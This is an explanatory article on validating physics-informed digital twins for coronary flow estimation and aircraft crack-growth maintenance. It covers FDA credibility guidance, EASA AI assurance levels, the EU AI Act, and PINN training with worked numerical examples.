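# Interpretability and robustness requirements for physics-informed digital twins in surgery and aircraft maintenance

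## What a physics-informed digital twin is and why acceptance is difficult

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical thing, such as one patient's coronary arteries or one aircraft's wing. Its users update it with data from that thing and consult it when making decisions. A physics-informed digital twin combines machine learning with physical equations, such as those for blood flow or crack growth in metal. The name "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010. Much of the early work dealt with airframes and aircraft engines, and medical applications came later.

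Surgeons and maintenance engineers both want such models because they have to act on something they cannot fully see, and a wrong decision can kill. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the model is good enough to act on, and that judgement depends heavily on its interpretability and robustness. Interpretability is the degree to which a competent person can see what a model's parts stand for and why it gives its output. Robustness is the degree to which a model stays accurate, or signals that it is not, when conditions differ from those its builders assumed.

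### The two-way link

The most widely used definition comes from the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). It says that a digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, takes in new data from that system, can predict beyond the data it already has, and informs decisions. The central requirement is a two-way link, in which data from the physical object change the model and the model's predictions change what people or control software do to the object or measure on it next. Neither direction has to be fast. The report's examples include an aircraft engine model that engineers update after flights and a tumour model that doctors update after a scan and then use to plan treatment.

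An ordinary simulation has no two-way data loop with the object it models. An engineer may compute the stresses in a wing from its design drawings, and nothing that later happens to a real wing changes the computation. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) follows a scheme that classifies models by how data move between the object and the model. In a "digital model", people transfer the data by hand. In a "digital shadow", data flow automatically from the object to the model, but not back. The scheme reserves the word "twin" for models with automatic flow in both directions. The National Academies' definition is looser because it lets a human close the loop. The looser definition suits surgery and aircraft maintenance better, because a surgeon or an engineer nearly always makes the decision.

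Much of what is called a digital twin meets neither standard. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) checked 149 health studies against the National Academies' definition and found that 18 met it. In 17 of those, the twin gave recommendations to a person. In the other, a heart model linked to a defibrillator acted on the patient automatically. Another 31 studies described a model of an individual patient that was used for one decision and then received no further data.

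### A coronary artery and an airframe part

Two decisions show what is at stake. The first is whether to treat a narrowed coronary artery in a patient with chest pain. Fractional flow reserve (FFR) is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, in the aorta, while a drug such as adenosine holds blood flow at its maximum. If the aortic pressure is 100 mmHg and the pressure beyond the narrowing is 75 mmHg, FFR is 0.75. Cardiologists usually take a value of 0.80 or below to mean that the narrowing leaves the heart muscle with too little blood, and they then consider a stent or bypass surgery. The degree of narrowing on a scan is a poor substitute for FFR. *Advanced quantitative CT for coronary artery disease* (Mihalcioiu, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about half of the narrowings doctors find on CT significantly restrict flow.

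Measuring FFR directly means threading a pressure wire into the artery, but software can also estimate it from a CT scan. The software reconstructs the patient's arteries in three dimensions, then solves the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, for the blood inside them. A scan of a resting patient does not show how the blood would flow under adenosine, so the calculation also needs physiological rules. *Current State of Computed Tomography Derived Fractional Flow Reserve (FFR-CT)* (Mortada, Buckingham and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules used in the US company HeartFlow's product: resting blood flow rises with the mass of heart muscle, resistance in the smallest vessels falls as the arteries get wider, and the response to adenosine is predictable.

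Cardiologists often call this product a digital twin. *Digital twins and simulations in transcatheter coronary and structural heart interventions* (Skalidis, Stalikas and colleagues, 2025) does so too. A planning version lets the operator place a virtual stent and see the predicted FFR after stenting. Under the National Academies' definition, though, an estimate from one scan is a personalised model used once. It becomes a twin only when later measurements are used to update it. This difference matters less for acceptance than it may seem, because a model used once still has every problem except those caused by updating.

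The second decision is when to inspect a metal part of an aircraft. Repeated loading makes small cracks grow, and aircraft designers assume that some cracks will. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), guidance from the US aviation regulator, bases the inspection programme on the time a crack needs to grow from the smallest size an inspector can detect to the largest size at which the structure still carries its required load. A common equation for that growth is the Paris law:

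da/dN = C (ΔK)ᵐ

Here a is the crack length and N the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. ΔK measures how strongly each cycle loads the crack tip; it rises in proportion to the stress and to the square root of the crack length. C and m are constants of the material. Adding up the cycles between the two crack sizes gives the life available for finding the crack. US military practice sets the repeat inspection at no more than half that life. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* justifies such a margin on the grounds that analysis and laboratory tests may not account for every uncertainty in service.

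A twin could replace a fixed maintenance schedule with one for the individual aircraft. *A Streaming Sparse Cholesky Method for Derivative-Informed Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Vashishtha, Logakannan and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which an inspection every 50,000 cycles updates the crack forecast, which then guides maintenance. The "physical" aircraft was also a simulation, so the demonstration shows that the loop of inspection, forecasting and maintenance runs, but it could not have revealed any behavior of real metal that the simulation leaves out.

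### Equations, learned models and surrogates

The flow calculation and the Paris law are mechanistic models. Their builders start from physical or physiological equations and then fill in the values for one patient or one part. A learned model is a general-purpose function, often a neural network, fitted to examples of inputs and outputs. A hybrid model combines the two. The choice depends largely on the data. A manufacturer with sensor records from a whole fleet of engines can rely more on learning, because most new flights resemble old ones. A cancer patient has only a handful of scans, and the doctor wants to know about a treatment that patient has never had, so the model must rely more on equations.

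Mechanistic models are often slow. Mortada and colleagues put the off-site flow calculation at one to five hours per patient, which is acceptable for a planned procedure but too slow for a decision needed within ten minutes. Estimating how far off the answer might be also takes a long time, because the direct method is to repeat the calculation many times with slightly different inputs. A thousand one-hour runs would keep a single machine busy for about six weeks.

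A surrogate is a fast model that stands in for the slow one. *Review in coronary functional evaluation methods* describes one that Zhifan Gao and colleagues built for the coronary case. They generated 13,000 synthetic artery trees, computed the FFR of each with a simplified, one-dimensional flow simulation, and trained a neural network on the results. The network's output agreed strongly with pressure-wire measurements in 180 real cases. The synthetic trees made up for a shortage of clinical data, but the network could learn about flow only what the simplified simulation contained.

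DEEPVESSEL FFR, a commercial product from Keya Medical, is fast but is not a surrogate in this sense. It estimates FFR in minutes from a learned relation between the shape of the arteries and the FFR value, without explicitly simulating flow. Developers can also build physical knowledge into the learning itself, through the training data, the training objective or the structure of the model. Such knowledge is called a physics-based bias. The best-known example is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), which learns to fit data while keeping the error in given equations small.

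### Four kinds of error

A CT-based FFR of 0.78 or a forecast that a crack has 40,000 cycles left may be wrong for any of four different reasons.

**Input data.** The flow calculation starts from the shape of the artery, but calcium in the artery wall "blooms" on CT, making the channel look narrower than it is. Mortada and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much this matters: in some analyses, heavily calcified arteries more often gave falsely low FFR values, but in a multicentre Chinese trial, accuracy hardly changed with the amount of calcium. For the airframe part, the uncertain inputs are the measured crack length and the loads. With a crack-growth exponent of m = 3, a typical value for metals, a stress 10 per cent higher than recorded makes the crack grow 33 per cent faster and cuts the remaining life by a quarter.

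An equation can have the right form but the wrong parameter values. *Fractional Flow Reserve Measurement Using Dynamic CT Perfusion Imaging* notes that the CT method relies on population data for the response to adenosine, which may not fit the individual. More data do not always help, because some parameters are not identifiable, meaning that the available data cannot determine their values uniquely. In the Paris law, for example, if the stress is the same in every cycle but unknown, the material constant C and the stress enter the growth rate only as a product. An engineer who measures only crack length therefore cannot tell whether a crack is growing fast because the material is poor or because the loads are high.

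Unmodelled behaviour consists of real effects that a twin's equations leave out or get wrong. HeartFlow's calculation treats blood as a fluid of constant viscosity, which is only approximately true, and its rule for the smallest vessels may fail in a patient whose small vessels are diseased. The basic Paris law ignores the order in which loads arrive, although the FAA lists load sequence among the factors that complicate crack growth. Adjusting the law's constants, C and m, cannot remove this error under all conditions. A modeller can add a discrepancy term, which is a learned or statistical correction for the gap between the mechanistic model and reality.

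**Surrogate error.** A surrogate adds its own error, which is the difference between its output and the full simulation's output for the same input. This error is the easiest to measure because it requires only more simulation runs, and no patients or aircraft. It is also easy to mistake for the total error, but a surrogate that matches its simulation to within 0.01 FFR also reproduces the simulation's errors.

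Engineers use three kinds of checks to assess these errors. Verification is checking that the software implements the equations correctly and solves them accurately enough. For example, a programmer might run the flow code on a straight tube, where the exact answer is known. The software can pass this check even if the equations are wrong for the patient. Validation is checking the model against independent observations, such as pressure-wire readings or cracks that inspectors measure after the forecast. It measures the combined effect of all the errors, some of which may cancel, so a good result in one group of patients does not show that each part of the model is right. Uncertainty quantification is estimating how far a prediction may be off and how much each cause contributes. If an FFR of 0.78 has an uncertainty of 0.02 either way, its range just reaches the threshold; if the uncertainty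 is 0.10, the result is little help in deciding whether to treat. Tudor and colleagues reviewed 149 health studies, of which two explicitly mentioned this group of checks.

How much error is tolerable depends on the context of use and the model risk. The context of use is the model's stated role and scope in answering a particular question, and the model risk is the chance that relying on it leads to a wrong decision and harm. The coronary figures show why a single accuracy number is not enough. *Cardiac CT for personalized phenotyping in stable coronary artery disease* reports a meta-analysis of 43 studies and 5,236 patients in which CT-based FFR and the wire measurement agreed in 82.2 per cent of cases on whether a narrowing was above or below 0.80. To reach 90 per cent, doctors would have to trust only estimates above 0.90 or below 0.49. The range in between includes the 0.80 threshold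 and many of the patients the test is meant for. Mortada and colleagues add that accuracy has stayed at roughly 80 per cent since 2014 while computing times have fallen sharply. Surrogates and learned models could make computation faster, but slow computation was apparently not what limited accuracy.

### Why adding physics does not settle the matter

Equations make a model easier to interpret. A cardiologist can find where the computed pressure drops along the artery and look at the scan there. An engineer can compare a fitted C with laboratory values for the same alloy. The National Academies argue similarly that in hybrid models, a learned component can flag a pattern of failures in engine parts, and a mechanistic component can then point to a root cause. Yet in the same report, they list interpretability, uncertainty and validation among the main gaps in hybrid modelling, and say that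 hybrids containing black-box deep learning are especially hard to check.

A digital twin is harder to accept when its equations are incomplete. Suppose that cracks in one aircraft grow faster than the Paris law predicts. If the engineer leaves the model unchanged, it stays readable but the inspections come too late. Refitting the law's coefficient C to the observed cracks will probably improve the next forecast, but C then includes effects that the law omits and no longer describes the alloy. Adding a neural network as a discrepancy term may give a still better fit. The network may have learned an effect of load sequence, a faulty load sensor or a bad batch of metal, and the improved forecast looks the same in each case. If the aircraft then moves to a different kind of mission, the correction might still work or might be badly wrong, and the engineer has no obvious way to tell which from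 the fit alone.

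## Stating the decision and the evidence it requires

Regulators begin with the decision a model will inform and ask for more evidence when more depends on the model. For example, an engineer who doubts a crack forecast may still be able to use it to bring some inspections forward if the scheduled ones stay in place, since an error would only lead to a few hours of unnecessary work. Using the forecast to postpone inspections requires more evidence because an error could leave a crack growing unseen.

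The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed procedure for stating how a physics-based model will be used and what evidence that use requires. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is the FDA's final guidance for manufacturers who use simulations to support an application, including those whose product is itself simulation software. It builds on ASME V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, and keeps the standard's central idea that the riskier it is to rely on a model, the more thoroughly its developer should check it. The procedure, which the FDA explained in a webinar of the same title (2024), has nine steps. The manufacturer states the use and rates the risk in the first three, plans the evidence in the next three, and gathers, judges and reports the evidence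 in the last three.

### From a question to a level of risk

The first step is to state the question of interest, which is the decision or concern that the model will help with. It has to be a narrow question about the world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The FDA gives the example of whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading its makers expect. For software that estimates FFR from a CT scan, the question could be whether this patient's narrowing restricts blood flow enough to justify a stent or bypass surgery.

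In step two, the manufacturer describes the context of use: what the model represents, its main inputs and outputs, where the inputs come from, and how the outputs help to answer the question. The description must also cover any other information relevant to the answer, such as laboratory, animal or clinical data. The description largely determines how much evidence the manufacturer must provide.

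In step three, the manufacturer rates the model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is the weight the model's output carries in the decision compared with other information. Decision consequence is the severity and likelihood of the harm that could follow if the decision is wrong. The manufacturer combines the two ratings on a grid to get an overall risk level.

A webinar participant asked whether this step also rates the model's robustness. Pras Pathmanathan, the FDA scientist who presented the guidance, said it does not. The manufacturer assumes that the decision is wrong, asks what would happen to the patient, and weights the answer by the model's influence. A developer therefore cannot lower the risk rating with good test results. Those results count later, when the developer must show that the evidence is strong enough for the risk.

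The coronary software's rating depends on how its estimate is used, even when the software, patients and threshold stay the same. Suppose a cardiologist considers the estimated FFR alongside the patient's symptoms and a stress test, and measures the pressure with a wire before treating anyone whose estimate is inconclusive. Now suppose a hospital treats every patient with an estimate of 0.80 or below and sends everyone else home without further tests. The ratings below are illustrative, because the FDA leaves it to the manufacturer to propose and defend them.

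| | Used beside other tests | Sole basis for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does this narrowing justify treatment? | Does this narrowing justify treatment? |
| Other information | Symptoms, stress test, pressure wire in doubtful cases | None |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High: an untreated narrowing or an unnecessary procedure | High: the same harms |
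| Model risk | Medium | High |

Only the model's influence has changed. FDA officials drew the same contrast, placing influence at the lower end if a clinician should also use other sources and calling it high if the model's output alone determines the therapy.

In published results, CT-based FFR agrees with the pressure wire 82.2 per cent of the time. If the estimate alone decided treatment, about 178 of every 1,000 decisions would therefore differ from those based on the wire. With other tests available, a cardiologist can catch some of those errors, but only by doing more of the invasive measurements that the software was meant to avoid.

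The low rating also depends on how cardiologists use the model's output. Its influence is high if busy doctors usually act on the number alone, even if the manufacturer describes it as an addition to other tests. Finn Donaldson, an FDA reviewer, said at the webinar that when the model is itself the device, influence is generally higher and the FDA may expect more credibility.

### Planning the evidence and judging it

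Step four is to choose the evidence. ASME V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a manufacturer can compare its model with a well-controlled laboratory experiment. This comparison works for a question such as how much an MRI scanner heats a metal implant, but less well for a model of a living patient's circulation. The FDA therefore widened the range of evidence. Pathmanathan's webinar slides (2024) list eight kinds, given here with examples from the coronary case.

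| Kind of evidence | What it could be for a coronary flow model |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests for software bugs, such as computing flow in a straight tube with a known answer |
| 2. Model calibration | How closely the model fits the measurements that its developers used to set its parameters |
| 3. Bench test validation | Comparison with pressures in a laboratory replica of an artery |
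| 4. In vivo validation | Comparison with pressure-wire readings in patients, or with measurements in animals |
| 5. Population-based validation | Comparison of the range of FFR in many virtual patients with the range in a real population |
| 6. Emergent model behaviour | The model reproduces a known effect that nobody built in, such as swirling flow behind a tight narrowing |
| 7. Model plausibility | Reasons for accepting the equations and assumptions, such as constant blood viscosity |
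| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification under the conditions of use | Estimates of numerical error and uncertainty for scans like those the software will receive |

The order is not a ranking. The FDA recommends that every submission include code verification, an estimate of numerical error, and evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour. That evidence can come from validation, calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility. Calibration is weak support because the developers adjusted the model to fit the data it is compared with. A manufacturer would find it hard to defend software that directs treatment on such evidence alone. Pathmanathan said that for clinical tools like HeartFlow's, it often makes sense to validate only against clinical or animal data.

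In step five, the manufacturer specifies what counts as enough evidence. For each kind of evidence, it names credibility factors, which are the features that make the evidence stronger or weaker, and describes levels of rigour for each factor. The standard's factor for the number of samples in a bench test has three levels: one sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. The manufacturer then picks a target level to match the model risk. If the risk falls between two levels, the manufacturer uses the higher one by default but can argue for the lower. Some factors may be above the target and some below.

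Manufacturers may also define their own factors. In the coronary case, a sensible one would be how closely the patients in the validation study resemble the software's intended patients. The lowest level might be typical patients from one hospital, the middle level patients from several hospitals, and the highest level enough patients with heavy calcium or diseased small vessels to estimate the error in each group separately. The middle level might be enough for software that cardiologists use alongside other tests. If the decision depends on the software alone, the manufacturer should probably aim for the highest level, because no other test will be available to correct its errors in patients for whom the equations work badly.

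In step six, the first of two judgements of adequacy, the manufacturer explains before doing the studies why the planned evidence would justify the use if the results are as expected. The FDA recommends submitting this plan as a Q-Submission, a formal request for feedback. The manufacturer carries out the plan in step seven and judges adequacy again in step eight, using the actual results. If the results fall short of a target, the manufacturer may still argue that they suffice. This judgement can consider how close the predictions are to the decision threshold, where even a small error can change the treatment. Step nine is a self-contained report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results, that sets out the question, context of use, risk, evidence and limitations.

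Stating in advance what evidence would be enough makes it harder to settle afterwards for whatever the studies show. This protection is partial, because a manufacturer can explain away a missed target and much of the assessment rests on engineering and clinical judgement. Brent Craven, another FDA official, called the justification "somewhat subjective sometimes". Still, the manufacturer has to write down its reasons, so a reviewer can dispute them. When a participant asked whether simulation alone could support approval of a device in the highest risk class, Donaldson said that it could in theory but would be challenging in practice.

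### The gap for hybrid models

HeartFlow and DEEPVESSEL FFR give cardiologists the same kind of number. This guidance applies to HeartFlow's flow calculation, but it appears not to cover learned products such as DEEPVESSEL FFR, because the FDA excluded stand-alone machine learning.

The guidance covers only the first-principles components of hybrid models. Pathmanathan gives two examples of such models: a first-principles model with a learned part inside it, and a surrogate, which is a machine-learning model trained on a first-principles model's results. Asked in January 2024 how to assess a model that combines physical and learned parts, Pathmanathan advised manufacturers to separate the parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physical part, and use the FDA's other resources for the learned part. Pathmanathan expected more such models and hoped the agency could publish more specific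 guidance in future. Meanwhile, the officials advised manufacturers to discuss the whole model with the FDA early, in a single Q-Submission if they wished.

This advice works fairly well for a surrogate, because the developer can verify and validate the flow simulation first, then measure how far the surrogate departs from it. The learned and physical parts are harder to separate when the developer trains the learned part inside the physical model and corrects it using only the final output.

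A simplified coronary model shows why. Blood passes first through the narrowing, which has resistance Rₛ, and then through the small vessels of the heart muscle, which have resistance Rₘ. If the pressure in the veins is negligible,

FFR = Rₘ / (Rₘ + Rₛ)

Suppose the true values are Rₛ = 1 and Rₘ = 4 in arbitrary units, so the true FFR is 0.80. The physical part of the model computes Rₛ from the scan, and a neural network estimates Rₘ from the mass of heart muscle. The developer trains the network by comparing the model's final FFR with pressure-wire readings. At the training hospital, calcium makes the narrowings look tighter than they are, so the computed Rₛ is 1.5. The network then learns to estimate Rₘ as 6 instead of 4, because 6 / (6 + 1.5) is also 0.80.

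A hospital with a better scanner now uses the model, and the physical part correctly computes Rₛ = 1. The network still gives 6, so the model reports 6/7, or about 0.86. The better scans therefore make a patient at the threshold for treatment appear to be safely above it.

Assessing the parts separately could easily miss the two cancelling errors. The flow code solves its equations correctly. The network's value for Rₘ is 50 per cent too high, but a reviewer can see that only with independent measurements of small-vessel resistance, which the developer may not have. Comparing the whole model with pressure-wire measurements would not reveal the errors either if all the patients came from the training hospital. The developer would have to suspect beforehand that errors might be cancelling, and test the assembled model on scans where they no longer do.

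A PINN is even harder to separate into physical and data-driven parts, because it is a single network whose weights reflect both the equations and the data. A reviewer can check whether its output satisfies the equations, but it has no separate physical component to verify.

### How EASA grades AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approaches the problem from the other side. The FDA's guidance is about models built from equations, while EASA's new framework is about artificial intelligence, and it began with models that learn from data. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels:

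- **Level 0:** AI gathers and analyses information automatically, without dealing directly with a user and without a link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2:** AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically, under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A twin that forecasts crack growth and recommends an inspection date to an engineer would probably be Level 1. If it changed the maintenance schedule by itself and the engineer could overrule it, it would be closer to Level 2.

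These levels describe how much authority people hand to the AI, which is different from the FDA's model influence. If an engineer makes every decision but has only the forecast to go on, the level would be low and the influence high. In *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's article on the framework, EASA describes safety impact as an additional criterion, alongside the levels, for setting assurance requirements. In its September paper, EASA also ties assurance effort to how far people rely on the system, and warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, since users can trust an output too much or too little.

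The same paper makes a proposal that matters directly for maintenance twins. An approved organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool it uses (formally show that the tool is fit for the job) if somebody fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

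If inspectors use a crack forecast to decide where on a wing to look first, and then examine the whole wing anyway, the inspection checks the forecast and the tool may be exempt from qualification. If the operator instead uses the forecast to extend the inspection interval from 10,000 to 15,000 cycles, nobody looks at the part during the extra 5,000 cycles, so the operator relies on the forecast before anyone has verified it. An engineer who finds the forecast plausible has not independently verified it, and a second program that uses the same load records and crack-growth law would repeat many of the same errors. The exemption therefore mostly suits twins that save little inspection work. An operator that wants maintenance credit, which is approval to replace or postpone a scheduled task based on monitoring, would normally have to qualify the tool.

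### Where the European aviation rules stand

EASA's September paper sets out an approach and has no legal force. The formal rules are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Comments closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to comply. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

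EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for particular areas of aviation. It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had also not yet responded to comments on the first proposal. A maintenance organisation could then see what EASA was likely to ask for, but not how the requirements would fit into the maintenance rules it already follows.

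EASA also publishes concept papers that set out objectives before they become rules. The 2024 issue covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and one of its use cases is controlling corrosion through inspections based on how an aircraft has been used. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit facts and rules).

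*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains that engineers normally trace each function of aircraft software to a written requirement, but cannot do this for the individual outputs of a learned model. EASA instead wants the developer to define the conditions under which the system should work and show that it performs well within them. For a crack-growth twin, those conditions might include the alloy, the range of loads and the smallest crack that inspectors can measure. The essay adds that a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never where a failure would be catastrophic.

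EASA's 2024 concept paper uses "hybrid AI" to mean a combination of AI techniques, such as machine learning with symbolic AI. A neural network that corrects the Paris law is a hybrid in a different sense, because it combines machine learning with a physical equation. Under EASA's classification the network is machine learning, while the Paris law can be solved by ordinary software, which would presumably come under the existing rules for such software. The developer therefore faces much the same division as under the FDA's guidance, and the same risk that errors in the two parts cancel during training but no longer cancel in service.

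### The EU AI Act and its dates

EASA drafted its proposal in response to the EU AI Act, a general law that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". As passed in 2024, the Act puts AI-based medical software in this class if the software already needs assessment as a medical device by an outside organisation, known in the EU as a notified body. Bridio, Deceuninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *The computational model lifecycle* that notified bodies need specialised expertise to judge whether a computational model is credible.

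The original date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, was 2 August 2027, but it no longer holds. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, in June 2026, and *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has simply given itself more time. The European Commission had proposed 2 August 2028 as the latest date for AI in regulated products. A manufacturer should check the adopted text before planning around that date, since negotiators can change both the deadlines and the list of products.

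Aviation has no comparable single date. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the requirements for high-risk AI apply to aircraft through aviation rules. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as support for deploying AI in the areas that Article 108 identifies. The date that applies to a maintenance twin will therefore depend on when EASA finishes its rules and whether they cover that use.

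Some twins may fall outside the Act, which defines AI partly by the ability to infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. A twin that only solves equations its developers wrote probably does not meet that definition, but adding even a small learned correction could bring it under the Act.

### What users must be told, and how accurate is accurate enough

None of the FDA's nine steps requires a manufacturer to explain an individual result to the clinician, and the credibility report goes to the agency. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the credibility procedure without showing a surgeon why the model gave a particular FFR. Donaldson noted that software devices must meet further requirements under separate guidance, so the manufacturer may still owe the surgeon some information.

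The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make its operation transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. For coronary software, that could mean telling the cardiologist how large the error tends to be in heavily calcified arteries. The Act does not require a provider to trace every prediction back to its physical causes.

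EASA expects users, organisations and authorities to receive the information they need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. Its 2024 concept paper separates explanations for operators from those for developers and for analysis after operations. A maintenance engineer might need the forecast and its error range, the date of the last inspection, and a warning if recent flights differed from those in the training data. Someone investigating a missed crack would also want to know how much of the forecast came from the Paris law and how much from the neural network.

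Giving people usable information about a model is a more modest aim than making the model interpretable. The network that learned Rₘ = 6 could come with clear instructions, a correct accuracy figure and a neat display of pressure along the artery, but its central quantity would still be wrong and the cardiologist would have no way of knowing.

Neither the FDA nor EASA sets one accuracy figure for all models. The FDA leaves the level of credibility to be settled case by case, and ASME V&V 40 gives no formula for scoring it. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, and the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A single figure would make little sense because accuracy that is acceptable for choosing which patients to test further might be unacceptable for choosing whom to treat. The developer has to propose a figure for the particular use, state which patients or aircraft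 it applies to, and persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

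## Choosing how physics enters the model

After settling the model's use and the evidence it needs, a developer has to decide where in the model to put the physics. That choice determines which physical laws the output is certain to satisfy, how much data and computing the developer needs, and how long a surgeon or engineer waits for an answer.

Machine-learning researchers call any built-in preference for some answers over others a "bias"; the term does not imply unfairness. A physics-based bias can be built into the training data, the training objective or the model's structure. Watson et al., in *Machine Learning with Physics Knowledge for Prediction*, divide the field in much the same way, into data augmentation, objective functions and structured models.

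The simplest option is to train an ordinary network on examples from a physical simulation, as Zhifan Gao's group did with 13,000 synthetic artery trees. A developer can also add examples that follow from a symmetry. Rotating an artery in space does not change its FFR, so each tree can appear in several orientations with the same answer. Neither method guarantees that the network's output obeys the physics, because the network learns the physics only as a pattern in the examples. For an unusual artery, it could output an FFR above 1, which would mean that blood gained pressure by passing through a narrowing. Most of the computing time is spent before training. At an hour per simulation, 13,000 trees would occupy one machine for about 18 months, which is a good reason to use a simplified simulation.

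Putting the physics in the training objective means adding a penalty for breaking an equation. This is a soft constraint, so the network can still break the equation if doing so lowers another part of the objective. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* that even a large training set does not guarantee that the output obeys the equation. They add that a simulated system that conserves energy only approximately may behave in a qualitatively different way from the real one.

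A hard constraint is part of the model's structure, so no setting of the weights can break it. For example, a developer can have a network output the logarithm of a crack's growth rate. The growth rate is then the exponential of that output, which is always positive, so the predicted crack can never shrink, even for loads unlike any in the training data. The predicted growth could still be ten times too fast, because the guarantee covers only the property the developer built in. The developer also needs a correct law and a way to write it into the model.

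### One training step of a PINN

A PINN relies on soft constraints. Its network takes a position and a time and outputs a quantity such as temperature or blood pressure. Training adjusts its weights to make one number, the loss L, as small as possible:

L = L_data + λL_equation + μL_boundary

L_data is the average squared difference between the network's output and the measurements. L_equation is the average squared equation error, or residual, which is the amount left over when the network's output is substituted into the physical equation. The software computes the residual at chosen "collocation points", which need no measurements. L_boundary is the average squared difference between the output and known values at the edges of the problem, such as the starting temperature or the pressure where blood enters the artery. The developer sets the weights λ and μ, which determine how much the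 equation and boundary errors count relative to the measurement error.

Suppose an engine part is 100 °C hotter than the hangar air when the engine stops. Let u be this temperature difference in units of 100 °C, so u starts at 1. If the part cools according to du/dt = −u, with t in hours, the exact solution is u = e⁻ᵗ. A sensor reading after one hour gives u = 0.4. To keep the arithmetic short, the straight line a + bt stands in for the network. It has two weights, whereas a real network has thousands and can fit curves. Training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, which predicts no cooling, and checks the equation at t = 0 and t = 1, with λ and μ both set to 1.

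1. The line gives 1 after an hour and the sensor gave 0.4, so L_data = 0.6² = 0.36.
2. The equation error is du/dt + u, which for the line is b + a + bt. It equals 1 at both points, so L_equation = 1.
3. The starting temperature is correct, so L_boundary = 0 and the total loss is 1.36.
4. The software computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. It is 3.2 for a and 4.2 for b.
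5. The software moves each weight against its gradient, here by a tenth of the gradient's size. The new weights are a = 0.68 and b = −0.42.

The step lowers the loss, the only measure of success the software uses, from 1.36 to 0.17. But the starting temperature, which was exactly right, is now 32 °C too low. Repeating the update many times brings the line to a = 0.92 and b = −0.54, which still starts 8 °C too low. To keep the starting temperature exact, a developer could write the line as 1 + bt, which makes it a hard constraint.

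The output u = 0 also satisfies the cooling equation exactly at every point and time. Only the sensor reading and the starting temperature rule it out, so a PINN with badly chosen loss weights can give a useless answer even when its equation error is very low.

If the cooling rate is unknown, the developer can treat it as another trainable weight and estimate it from the readings during training. Solving such inverse problems is the main attraction of PINNs for a twin, because quantities such as the resistance of a patient's small vessels are hard to measure directly.

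### How an average hides a local error

Suppose a narrowing takes up 1 per cent of an artery's length and the software checks the flow equations at 1,000 evenly spaced points, ten of which lie in the narrowing. A network with an equation error of 30 per cent at those ten points and zero everywhere else has an average squared error of 0.0009. A network with an error of 3 per cent at every point has the same average, so L_equation does not distinguish them. The first network is much worse for estimating FFR, though, because most of the pressure drop happens in the narrowing. With only 50 randomly placed points, there is a 60 per cent chance that none falls in the narrowing. Cracks pose the same difficulty, since the stress is concentrated in a tiny region around the tip.

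Developers can give more weight to points where the equation error is high, or keep adding points there. *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026) treats both as ways to increase the difficult region's influence on training. Either way, a reviewer should ask for the largest equation error and its location as well as the average.

### Projection onto a conservation law

Projection is a general way to impose a hard constraint. The model makes a prediction, and the software then replaces it with the nearest set of values that satisfies the physical law. Suppose a network predicts that 100 ml of blood a minute enters a fork in an artery and that 64 ml and 30 ml leave through the two branches, which leaves 6 ml unaccounted for. The nearest balanced values, measured by the sum of squared changes, are 98 ml in and 66 ml and 32 ml out.

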